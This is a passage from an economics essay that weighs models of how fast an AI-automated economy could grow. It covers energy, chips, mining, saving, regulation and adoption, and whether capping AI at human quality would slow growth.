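In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition for the United States with 71 industries. Unlike the example, his model doesn't let household consumption fall. He treats utility output, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to expand. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utility output takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep today's hours and 2.4 years if they run day and night.

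Utilities take longer to double once construction delays and consumption are included. If new capital takes half a year to start work and the economy invests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, which means average growth of about 17% a year, then 35%. Even if full automation arrived instantly, energy output would probably not grow explosively for several years.

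Binder also considers a separate robot economy that investors build from nothing. If they invest 13% of GDP each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot economy soon grows mainly from its own output.

These times are counted from when mature automation is ready to install. Binder notes that investors might take a while to redirect their money and that early automated construction might be slow. But he adds that the economy may already have shifted toward automation and capital goods by then, which would save time.

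### Other estimates of the doubling time

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They tentatively estimate that with current physical technology and plentiful AI labor, robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year. Their estimate agrees with Binder's, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series.

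Binder's model projects more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, if plants run day and night. As a check, he cites a 2025 Epoch AI study of component supplies, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The study also found that output of established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. But robot-making is a small industry, and small industries can grow much faster than the economy as a whole.

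The Second World War shows the same difference. American factories made about seven times as many aircraft in 1944 as in 1940, a doubling about every 17 months. Total US output never grew by as much as 20% in a year during the war, even with the government directing much of industry. Labor was scarce then, as it wouldn't be with robots. But the aircraft industry could also draw steel, workers and factories from the rest of the economy, which an economy expanding as a whole can't do.

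Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* suggests that an economy with factory-made labor could plausibly grow much faster, doubling every month or so. That would require each dollar of capital to yield more than $8 of output a year, over ten times what Binder's capital figures imply for the US today. Such a yield seems unachievable without radically better technology.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder still rules out new technology but lets firms choose methods that suit cheap robot labor. They could do without offices, build equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. American industry needs more capital per unit of output than it did in 1947, and its maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Binder's central estimate is that the redesigned economy would double in four to eight months. He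 is most confident about the savings from offices and corporate services, which alone would shorten the doubling time only to about nine months. The faster figures rest on rough guesses about how cheaply firms could build short-lived equipment and how well production methods from different decades would combine.

### Resources that investment can't increase

All these estimates assume that the economy can keep getting more of every input. Trammell and Korinek give a formula for the case in which one input, such as land, stays fixed. Suppose the fixed resource earns 5% of income and σ between it and everything else is 1:

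$$Y = AK^{0.95}R^{0.05}.$$

In steady growth, capital $K$ grows as fast as output. If output grows at the rate $g$, then $g = g_A + 0.95g$, which gives

$$g = \frac{g_A}{0.05}.$$

The steady growth rate of output equals productivity growth divided by the fixed resource's share of income. If that share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year when productivity grows by 1% a year, and by 30% when productivity grows by 1.5%.

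An economy that started growing faster than this would slow down very gradually, as in the earlier example with land. Without new technology, capital would have to grow a millionfold before output per machine halved.

If nothing can replace the resource, so that each unit of output always needs the same amount of it, productivity growth of 1% a year allows long-run growth of only 1%, not 20%. When σ is between 0 and 1, output has a ceiling that depends on how scarce the resource is. If the economy already uses the whole supply, output can rise at most 20-fold without new technology with σ at 0.5, and only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. As output nears the ceiling, the resource's share of income climbs from 5% toward 100%, so a low share today may not stay low.

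These ceilings apply only once a resource is in full use. An economy that uses a hundredth of the available sunlight could still expand a great deal, even if nothing could replace sunlight. In practice, the room for growth depends on how much of each resource remains and how much harder the rest is to get.

### Electricity

Power is the slowest essential industry to expand, and the economy couldn't grow faster than its power supply even if everything else were free. Power therefore delays the first doubling by several years and slows later doublings by an amount that depends on the energy source. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the equipment for generating solar electricity takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, compared with less than a month for machine tools.

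The next table compares energy sources in Binder's model. The 2030 costs for solar and nuclear power come from projections by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The model assumes that plants run day and night, that owners reinvest all output and that construction is instant.

| Energy source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels with oil and gas extraction five times as costly | 1.2 years |
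| Nuclear | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 1.5 years |

Binder's overall estimates understate this cost because they account for the move away from fossil fuels only by doubling the cost of mining and drilling. That lengthens the doubling time to just 1.0 years. With solar and four hours of battery storage instead, plus his own assumptions about construction delays and consumption, growth comes to roughly 22% a year, well below his figure and below the threshold for explosive growth. With the same storage, growth would still be nearly 50% a year if owners reinvested everything. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

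Better technology could remove much of the energy needed to build solar power. Binder sketches a solar power system of thin, short-lived panels that would generate the energy used to build it, including storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, in about ten days. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The design suggests that physics allows power generation to grow much faster than today's panels allow, but it is far from a tested product.

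### Chip plants

The fastest-growing economy Binder models devotes only about 0.5% of its output to data centers, so he doubts that chips would hold it back. Readers of his paper replied that more spending might not double production of the most advanced chips every year, because the supply chain is extremely complex and has long lead times. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the problem in detail and that the tables might obscure it by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry.

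This objection is stronger than the small share suggests, because a shortage of even a cheap input can halt production if nothing can replace it, and every AI worker needs chips. The most likely result is a delay of some years while chip plants and their suppliers expand, though older types of chip might fill part of the gap. Physical limits are much further away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production on Earth could grow roughly 300,000-fold before reaching them.

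### Mining and depletion

As the economy grows, metals would mainly take more capital and energy to produce. Mines extract the richest ores first, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much capital per ton in an economy five times its present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times its present size. Beyond that, miners might have to extract copper from ordinary rock, which could take hundreds of times more energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the most important metal for factories, would remain plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02.

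Rarer elements could be a bigger problem. In an economy ten times as large, mining each ton of dysprosium, which magnets need in order to work at high temperatures, would take seven times as much capital. Manufacturers could use weaker magnets, but their motors would perform worse.

Oil supplies, however, are limited. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital with today's methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that ran on oil would therefore stop growing after a doubling or two. Since electricity, gas and coal can replace oil for most uses, a shortage would raise costs for the economy as a whole rather than stop its growth. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for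 the climate.

### Construction times and permits

A half-built factory uses up steel and labor but produces nothing. The faster the economy grows, the more output it gives up while it waits. For a single industry, Binder derives

$$g = g_0 e^{-g\tau},$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate without delays and $\tau$ is the average time between using resources and getting a working plant. The table starts from his rate of 0.79 a year.

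| Average delay | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120% | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 63% | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 27% | 2.9 years |

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Ordinary construction times would slow growth substantially, but delays alone would have to reach about five years to bring it below 30%.

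A two-year wait for permits might postpone the boom by two years without making it slower, because a company waiting for permission hasn't yet used any steel or concrete, and it can apply for its next ten plants while it builds the current one. But if authorities approved only a fixed number of plants each year, companies could add no more than that number, however fast robots could build them.

### Land and waste heat

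Land limits solar power. By Binder's figures, panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or about 330 times the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. Covering a tenth of the land would supply about 33 times today's use, which an economy that doubled its energy use every two years would reach in ten years. Panels in deserts or at sea would compete less with farms and homes, but the limit would still be only a few doublings away.

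Nuclear power needs much less land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 100 times today's energy use, this heat would be about 3.5 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, while all the energy beamed down from space would be extra heat. For the economy to grow much further, the industries that use the most energy would have to move off the planet, or each unit of energy would have to produce far more output.

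Waste heat sets the firmest limit on economic growth on Earth, but a large growth explosion could happen before the economy reached it. If energy use rose in proportion to output, both would reach 100 times today's level after about 18 years of 30% annual growth.

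## Could saving, consumer demand, regulation or slow adoption prevent it?

Binder's automated economy doubles every 20 months only if its owners reinvest half of what it produces. The owners might prefer to consume more, and customers might want services that only people can provide. Governments might also restrict the machines, and cautious firms might be slow to adopt them.

### Would people save enough?

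People who expect to be much richer have a reason to save less, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Economists use a number, η, to describe how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. When consumption doubles, that value falls by a factor of $2^{\eta}$. If η is 2, someone who expects to consume twice as much in five years will save another dollar only if it grows to at least four dollars by then.

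AI would also raise the reward for saving, since the interest rate has to match what investors can earn by owning machines. The two effects combine into

$$\text{growth of consumption} = \frac{\text{interest rate} - \text{impatience}}{\eta},$$

where impatience is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later. The table sets impatience at 2% and assumes that machines earn 30% a year after wear.

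| η | Growth at 30% interest | Share of income saved | Interest rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 93% | 32% |
| 2 | 14% | 47% | 62% |
| 4 | 7% | 23% | 122% |

With fixed technology, ordinary preferences could therefore keep growth well below the explosive threshold. But Trammell and Korinek show that these preferences can't stop growth from accelerating if machines keep improving. The interest rate keeps rising, so for any fixed η, consumption has to grow faster and faster. If the interest rate started at 30% and rose by 2% of its value each year, growth would reach 30% after about 36 years if η were 2, and 70 years if η were 4. The exception is if people lose interest in further consumption so quickly as they get richer that η rises without limit.

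Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than wage earners, so automation could raise saving. They also cite models in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it. Binder expects companies and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals.

Automation might reduce the savings that fund it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help pay for machines that may reduce workers' income. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital and AI income alone can pay to maintain the machines and automate further.

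Suppose workers and owners each receive 50 a year, both save 20%, and continued automation costs 15 a year. Owners save only 10, so the other 5 must come from workers' savings. If another 25 of income moves to the owners, they save 15, enough to fund automation on their own. But if owners save only 10% of their income, the same shift reduces total saving from 15 to 12.5, which is too little to cover the cost.

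In Edhan and Hellman's model, more AI labor reduces workers' total income if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and AI labor exceeds 3, assuming capital's exponent is one third. Human-level AI would probably be a closer substitute than that, so workers' savings would shrink. But evidence suggests that owners save more than workers do, and if so, a funding shortage still seems unlikely.

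### Why investors spend so much less than GATE recommends

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), an imaginary planner sets the world's investment in AI to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and runs more AI workers, and some of the extra output pays for more computing. The model also makes rapid expansion more expensive.

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five biggest US spenders on AI infrastructure invested $381 billion that year and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The planner would invest so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do most of that work, getting it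 even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by assuming that AI developers lose much of the benefit of their research to others, and that investors see even odds that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together these assumptions cut investment in the model only to about 15% of world output. Investors might also fear future taxes and regulation, or doubt that robots will be cheap. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

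It seems to be stronger evidence of a problem with the model. GATE assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots, and that enough computing power will eventually automate any task. Its default settings produced growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, adds that the model has no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with market data. The model's planner also doesn't face the risk of bankruptcy that a real company takes when it builds too early.

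Investors' actual spending could make sense without explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment expected through 2027 would pay off if productivity in the AI sector rose 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030.

In GATE, growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho add their investment obstacles and assume that displaced workers never find other work, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. These results suggest that weak links may hold growth back less than many economists expect, but the results depend partly on investment far above anything investors have chosen.

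### Would people insist on human services?

Some services lose much of their value when a machine provides them. Trammell and Korinek cite a list by Korinek that includes childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Computers play chess better than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what customers buy.

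Experiments so far have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that in a study by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good after learning that some others couldn't buy it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, AI involvement greatly reduced this premium, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to copy. But in the market experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI outperformed games by both amateurs and professionals, and labeling a game as human-made didn't raise what people would pay for it.

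A game's designer isn't there when someone plays it, so this result is better evidence about manufactured products than about nursing or live music. None of these experiments shows what share of their income people would spend on human services if everything else were cheap.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much such preferences could limit growth. They apply the weak-links formula to consumers, assuming that people want humans to keep doing a fixed share of tasks and that displaced workers move into those tasks. The table shows by what factor GDP could grow if AI did all the other tasks in unlimited amounts.

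| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 8 | 128 |

Based on judgment rather than measurement, they consider a share of 5% to 10% and a σ of about 0.7 realistic, and conclude that human preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

The bottom-left figure supports their case less than they suggest. They argue that a rise of about this size would be explosive if it took less than a decade, but an eightfold rise over ten years averages only 23% a year. It would have to happen within eight years to average 30%. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that nearly identical values could plausibly block explosive growth if AI were too unreliable to work without people. If displaced workers couldn't move into human services, GDP would only double.

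They also reply that people may not be the only customers. AI systems that owned property and bought goods for themselves might not care whether a person had made those goods. Even if human preferences held GDP back, the number of factories, chips and weapons could still grow explosively.

### When factories boom and GDP doesn't

Suppose an economy spends 80% of its income on manufactured goods and 20% on human services. Factories produce 30% more every year, the amount of human services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5.

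| Year | Goods produced | Share of spending on goods | GDP | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 52% | 2.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 22% | 3.9 | 5% |
| 20 | 190 | 2% | 4.9 | 0.5% |

This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it lowers measured GDP growth because statisticians update each product's weight as prices change. By year 10, an hour of human service costs 190 times as many goods as it did at the start. If statisticians kept using the original prices, they would report that GDP had risen 152-fold by year 20 instead of 4.9-fold.

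The lower figure is correct because, as Erdil and Besiroglu show, GDP tracks how well off consumers are when preferences take this form. People in year 20 already have far more goods than they can enjoy, so extra goods add little. If all the displaced factory workers moved into human services, the ceiling on GDP would rise from fivefold to 25-fold.

Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices that the conversion relies on. He argues that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for. That is a good reason to count machines when assessing military power. But explosive growth is usually defined in terms of GDP, so a yearly doubling of physical output doesn't show that an economy meets that definition.

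Ordinary measurement errors seem less important. Statistical agencies can be slow to include new products, and they miss much of the value of free ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. GDP also leaves out whether people like their work. The designers in the games experiment enjoyed their jobs, and if AI replaced them, GDP wouldn't record the loss of that enjoyment.

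### Could governments hold it back?

Rules can keep a task human even after AI learns to do it. A licensing law might reserve court cases for human lawyers. Liability can have a similar effect without a ban, for example if a hospital's insurer insists that a doctor approve every diagnosis. A doctor who spends three minutes checking work that used to take 30 can handle ten times as many cases, but adding more AI systems can't raise that number further. Planning rules matter most for factories and power plants, especially if they cap the number approved each year.

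Governments could also restrict AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest limits on the largest training runs, or a strict reading of copyright law that denies developers their data. Large training runs need large data centers, so for some time inspectors could find them. But in the image recognition studies that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that needed ten times the permitted computing would fall within the limit in two and a half to four and a half years.

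Competition between governments weakens all these controls. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and that a US ban would leave China with a vastly larger industrial base. If two countries started out the same size and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be ten times as large after a decade. One permissive country could also raise world growth sharply. If it began with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would be about 10% at first and 24% after ten years.

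Human cloning shows that restraint can last when countries gain little by breaking it. Many countries ban it, and no cloned person has been confirmed in the 30 years since the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A cloned child would take as long to raise as any other and would give a country no obvious advantage. Countries gain more from nuclear power, but they can replace it with other sources of electricity, as Germany did when it closed its last reactors in 2023. France still relies mainly on nuclear plants. A country without AI workers would have no comparable substitute.

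Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite efforts at control. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons some eight decades after the first test, which suggests that regulation could work better than they imply. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips might similarly delay AI for a long time. Their other example is Britain, which tried and failed to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s. But Britain wanted to use the machines itself while keeping them from rivals, so its failure is weak evidence that an agreement would fail if every major power held back.

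### How fast would firms adopt it?

Slow adoption matters most for one-time gains. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but only 8% if it takes 30. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even a 10,000-fold rise wouldn't be explosive if it were spread evenly over 80 years. To be explosive, it would have to happen within about 35 years, and they consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They also expect growth to be concentrated near the end of the transition, when machines take over the last tasks holding back the rest.

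When machines build more machines, a late start delays the resulting growth but doesn't slow it once it begins. Binder therefore calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive.

Past technologies took decades to spread. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Factories had to change their layouts to get the full benefit. Electricity, cars and computers did not speed up growth in rich countries, though Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of them let an economy manufacture workers.

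Binder says generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but a technology can have many users and still do little of the work. The Anthropic scenarios, for instance, assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the work it could handle. AI that could do a whole job should spread faster, because a firm could give it assignments much as it would a new employee. New companies staffed by AI could also undercut firms that were slow to change. That pressure would be weakest in public services and licensed professions, where customers often can't switch to a cheaper rival.

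## How much speed is lost if AI never exceeds human quality?

High savings, light regulation and quick adoption would speed up growth whether or not AI exceeded human quality. Limiting AI to human quality matters only in models where growth depends on how good each worker is.

### Where quality enters the equations

AI only has to match people to remove the weak links. AI that never exceeds human quality could never do tasks that are beyond any person, but today's output doesn't depend on those tasks.

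Quality also affects output per worker. If each AI worker does $q$ times as much as a person, $N$ of them do the work of $qN$ people. An investor who pays $c$ for each worker therefore pays $c/q$ for one person's worth of work. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for an economy without new ideas, this gives

$$\text{growth rate} \;\propto\; (c/q)^{-0.7}.$$

Workers who were twice as good would raise growth by 62%, and so would workers at half the price.

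Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year, because hardware improves about 1.5-fold and software about threefold. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, even if the best systems never got better. Two years of falling prices would then make up for a 16-fold advantage in quality. They caution that the most useful work may need ever larger models, especially where opponents also have AI, as in cyber-defense.

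Better production workers would add much less if factories still needed their present equipment. In Binder's tables for American industry, with plants running today's hours, making human-quality labor completely free shortens the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 1.1. Workers of any quality could not shorten it much further unless they also found better production methods.

Capping AI at human quality could matter most in research. Growth models usually treat ten ordinary researchers as equal to one who is ten times as good, so $N$ researchers of quality $q$ make discoveries at a pace proportional to $(qN)^{\lambda}$. But λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and one excellent researcher has nobody to duplicate. If duplication reduces the gains from adding researchers but not the gains from quality, the pace is proportional to $qN^{\lambda}$ instead. The table shows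 how many ordinary researchers would then replace one who is ten times better, and how long prices would have to fall fourfold a year before the same budget could pay for them.

| λ | Ordinary researchers needed | Years of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 6.6 |

Adding researchers helps even less when a laboratory can run only a few experiments. If it can run 100 a year, researchers who are twice as good at choosing which ones to run will make twice as many discoveries, while more researchers with the same judgment may add almost none.

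### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI separates two kinds of progress in AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. He assumes that the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1.

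Both kinds of progress depend on the level of AI technology, $A$. When $A$ rises by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$ percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. Further advances also get harder, at a rate $\beta$. Progress keeps accelerating only if

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

If the first condition, on efficiency, fails, AI may learn more tasks, but developers have to spread the same computing power over all of them, and the number of AI researchers grows too slowly. If the second, on capability, fails, AI researchers multiply but have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't.

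Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, barely above the threshold. Each year, the computing needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. His capability estimate is much higher, at 3.45. It starts from the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours would lower the capability return to about 1.4.

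Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

Under a quality cap, capability would rise until AI could do every research task as well as a person, then stop. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, and he notes that full automation needs a different model. But if we set the human-only share to zero in his formula, research effort equals the number of people plus the number of AI workers. The capability condition then disappears, so the cap itself would not stop the acceleration. Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would depend only on the efficiency condition, which is met in 56% of the simulations.

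Estimates of the returns to research ($r$) also mostly remain valid under the cap. Tadepalli's data track the computing needed to reach a fixed score, so they measure savings that capped AI could still make. His definition of efficiency also includes doing a task better, and the cap would rule out some of those gains. The earlier software estimates hold performance fixed too. Anyone who raises them to account for AI getting smarter would have to undo that adjustment under the cap. The whole-economy estimate of 0.32 comes from a period when all researchers were human, so it may suit capped AI better than AI that far exceeds human ability.

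The poor efficiency data are a bigger problem. Tadepalli combines four estimates. Taken individually, they would put the return anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. He also leaves out superhuman judgment about what to research. That would be a serious omission in a forecast, but it is appropriate here because a quality cap rules out such judgment.

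### Can a crowd of students replace a great researcher?

In the standard model, only the total amount of research effort matters, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli built his model because this implication is hard to believe.

Whether they could depends on the problem. Suppose each student has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a solution in a year. If a million students worked independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it. If each student's chance is zero because none understands the question, adding more students won't help. A million copies of one AI model would also tend to miss the same things, so their combined chance could be far below 63%.

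For a large number of attempts to help, someone also has to recognize the right one. A computer can check a million attempted proofs, so making many attempts can work well in mathematics and in some kinds of programming. But nobody can easily check that many proposals for a new research program, so I think the objection is right about work of that kind, and the usual formulas exaggerate what a large number of workers can do there.

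The objection shows that a great researcher may be worth more than any number of beginners, so it matters where in the human range the cap lies. But because Radford is human too, it doesn't show that growth needs anything better than a great researcher.

### A cap at the median or at the best expert

AI that could do every job as well as the median person in that job, but no better, would be good enough for most production. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that AI workers costing about $15,000 each could bring 30% growth even if they were only as productive as the average American worker.

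A higher cap on AI quality would still speed up growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, points out that millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour. A wage of $100 is about 3.3 times the $30 an hour that Binder uses to value a robot's work. If pay reflects output, AI workers at the higher level would multiply growth by 2.3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. If prices fell fourfold a year, they would make up the same 3.3-fold difference in about ten months.

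A median cap would limit research more. If 5% of research tasks need an outstanding person and AI does the rest in unlimited amounts, then with σ at 0.5 the shortage of outstanding people would limit the speedup in research to 20-fold. If those people now spend half their time on work that AI could take over, the limit would be 40-fold. Even if research stayed 20 to 40 times as fast forever, productivity would eventually be only 2.6 to 3.3 times as high as otherwise, because ideas get harder to find. Growth could continue as the economy added more machines and AI workers, but better technology would no longer make growth accelerate without limit.

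If AI can match but not exceed the best human expert in each field, a shortage of top talent is no longer a bottleneck because, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, developers can copy their best system. A company could run a million AI researchers as good as Radford, though it is unclear how much the last hundred thousand would add.

### What if we could copy people?

Some writers have imagined a world with no minds better than ours, only many more of them.

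In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies people. He argues that copying would restore the old feedback loop between people, ideas and output, and that the economy could double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, making each copy takes 10 units, and the 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. If the number of new ideas stays proportional to the number of people, output passes ten times its starting level in the eleventh year, when it is growing by about 45% a year.

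That continuation assumes ideas never get harder to find, so it overstates how easily growth accelerates. Karnofsky notes that more people speed up progress only if their numbers grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and that researchers still dispute the historical evidence for the loop. He gives no calculation for monthly doubling. The people he imagines copying include the biologist Jennifer Doudna and Google's chief executive, so his argument fits a cap at the level of the best expert rather than the median one.

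In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes "ems", computer simulations of scanned human brains, and suggests that their economy might double every few weeks. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects nearly all ems to be copies of at most about a thousand people, mostly among the world's most productive. His working figure is a doubling every month, which would multiply output 4,096-fold in a year. He also expects ems to run faster than human brains, which would add further speed.

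Hanson gives two reasons for such a short doubling time. First, a 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Second, he writes in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that the world economy grew more than a hundred times faster after the change from foraging to farming, and sped up by more than a hundred times again after the change from farming to industry. Another change of that size would take less than a decade and make the economy double every month.

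The economist Bryan Caplan disputed both arguments in Econlib (2016). He assumed for the sake of argument that brain emulation would work, but expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, scarce resources and jobs that emulations would do badly. He thought monthly doubling of the economy was so improbable that the historical pattern gave almost no reason to expect it, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

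Caplan seems right about the monthly figure. A printer's motors and electronics come from other factories, which also need machines and power. Binder's tables, which include those suppliers, give a doubling time of about a year. But Caplan offers no calculation for his much lower limit, and listing bottlenecks doesn't show that together they would hold growth to 6% a year.

Shulman is the most explicit about quality, saying in his 80,000 Hours interview that his case mostly needs AI only at the upper end of human ability. He was responding to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who suggested that returns to greater intelligence might fall sharply, as in forecasting, where chaotic events limit even the best forecasters. A million times as much intelligence might not forecast the weather a million times better, but an economy could still build a million times as many machines.

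He calculates that 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth could supply about a million watts per person. The brain runs on 20 watts, so equally efficient hardware could run 50,000 AI minds per person on that power. If each worked around the clock at $100 an hour, it would do $876,000 worth of work a year, and all 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth. This is a good illustration of how much AI could produce through numbers alone, but the $44 billion isn't a forecast of income, because the price of that work would collapse long before there was so much of it.

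The introduction to the 80,000 Hours episode suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, because some complex living things reproduce in days. Those organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but people and AI may not know how to build factories that copy themselves so quickly.

Shulman relies on superhuman quality when he answers the objection that people will insist on human services. His robot nanny is wittier than any person and has learned from looking after millions of children. If AI never exceeded human quality, the robot could only match the best human nanny, though it would never sleep and would cost far less. More parents might then prefer a person, which could leave more spending on human work, whose supply machines can't increase.

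### Years to a tenfold economy

A small example shows how much delay the cap might cause. In it, investment can copy everything, including workers, so the returns to accumulable inputs ($d$) are 1. Growth starts at 10% a year, $r$ is 0.32 and λ is 1. If technology stood still, output would take 24 years to rise tenfold, compared with 78 years at 3% growth.

In the next scenario, AI does the research as well. For the uncapped cases, the table uses Shulman's guess that AI could plausibly be worth 4 to 16 times a typical person with a graduate degree, and applies this advantage from the start, but only in research. In the last column, the price of AI researchers also halves every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for computer hardware.

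| Quality of AI researchers | Years to tenfold output, fixed price | Years to tenfold output, falling price |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 19 | 11 |
| 4 times human | 13 | 8 |
| 16 times human | 8 | 6 |

Compared with the best uncapped case, the cap causes a delay of about 11 years at fixed prices but only five or six if prices fall. The cap also affects whether growth becomes explosive along the way. At fixed prices, the capped economy is growing by only 18% a year when it reaches ten times its original size, while the economy with the best researchers is growing by nearly 40%. With falling prices, the capped economy passes 30% after about eight years.

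The example favors the capped economy by setting λ at 1, which assumes that extra researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5, and duplication reduced the gains from adding researchers but not from improving their quality, a capped economy would need 256 times as many researchers, rather than 16 times, to keep up with the best uncapped one. On the other hand, both economies would first have to build robots and power plants, which could take several years regardless of researcher quality.

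## How fast would military power change?

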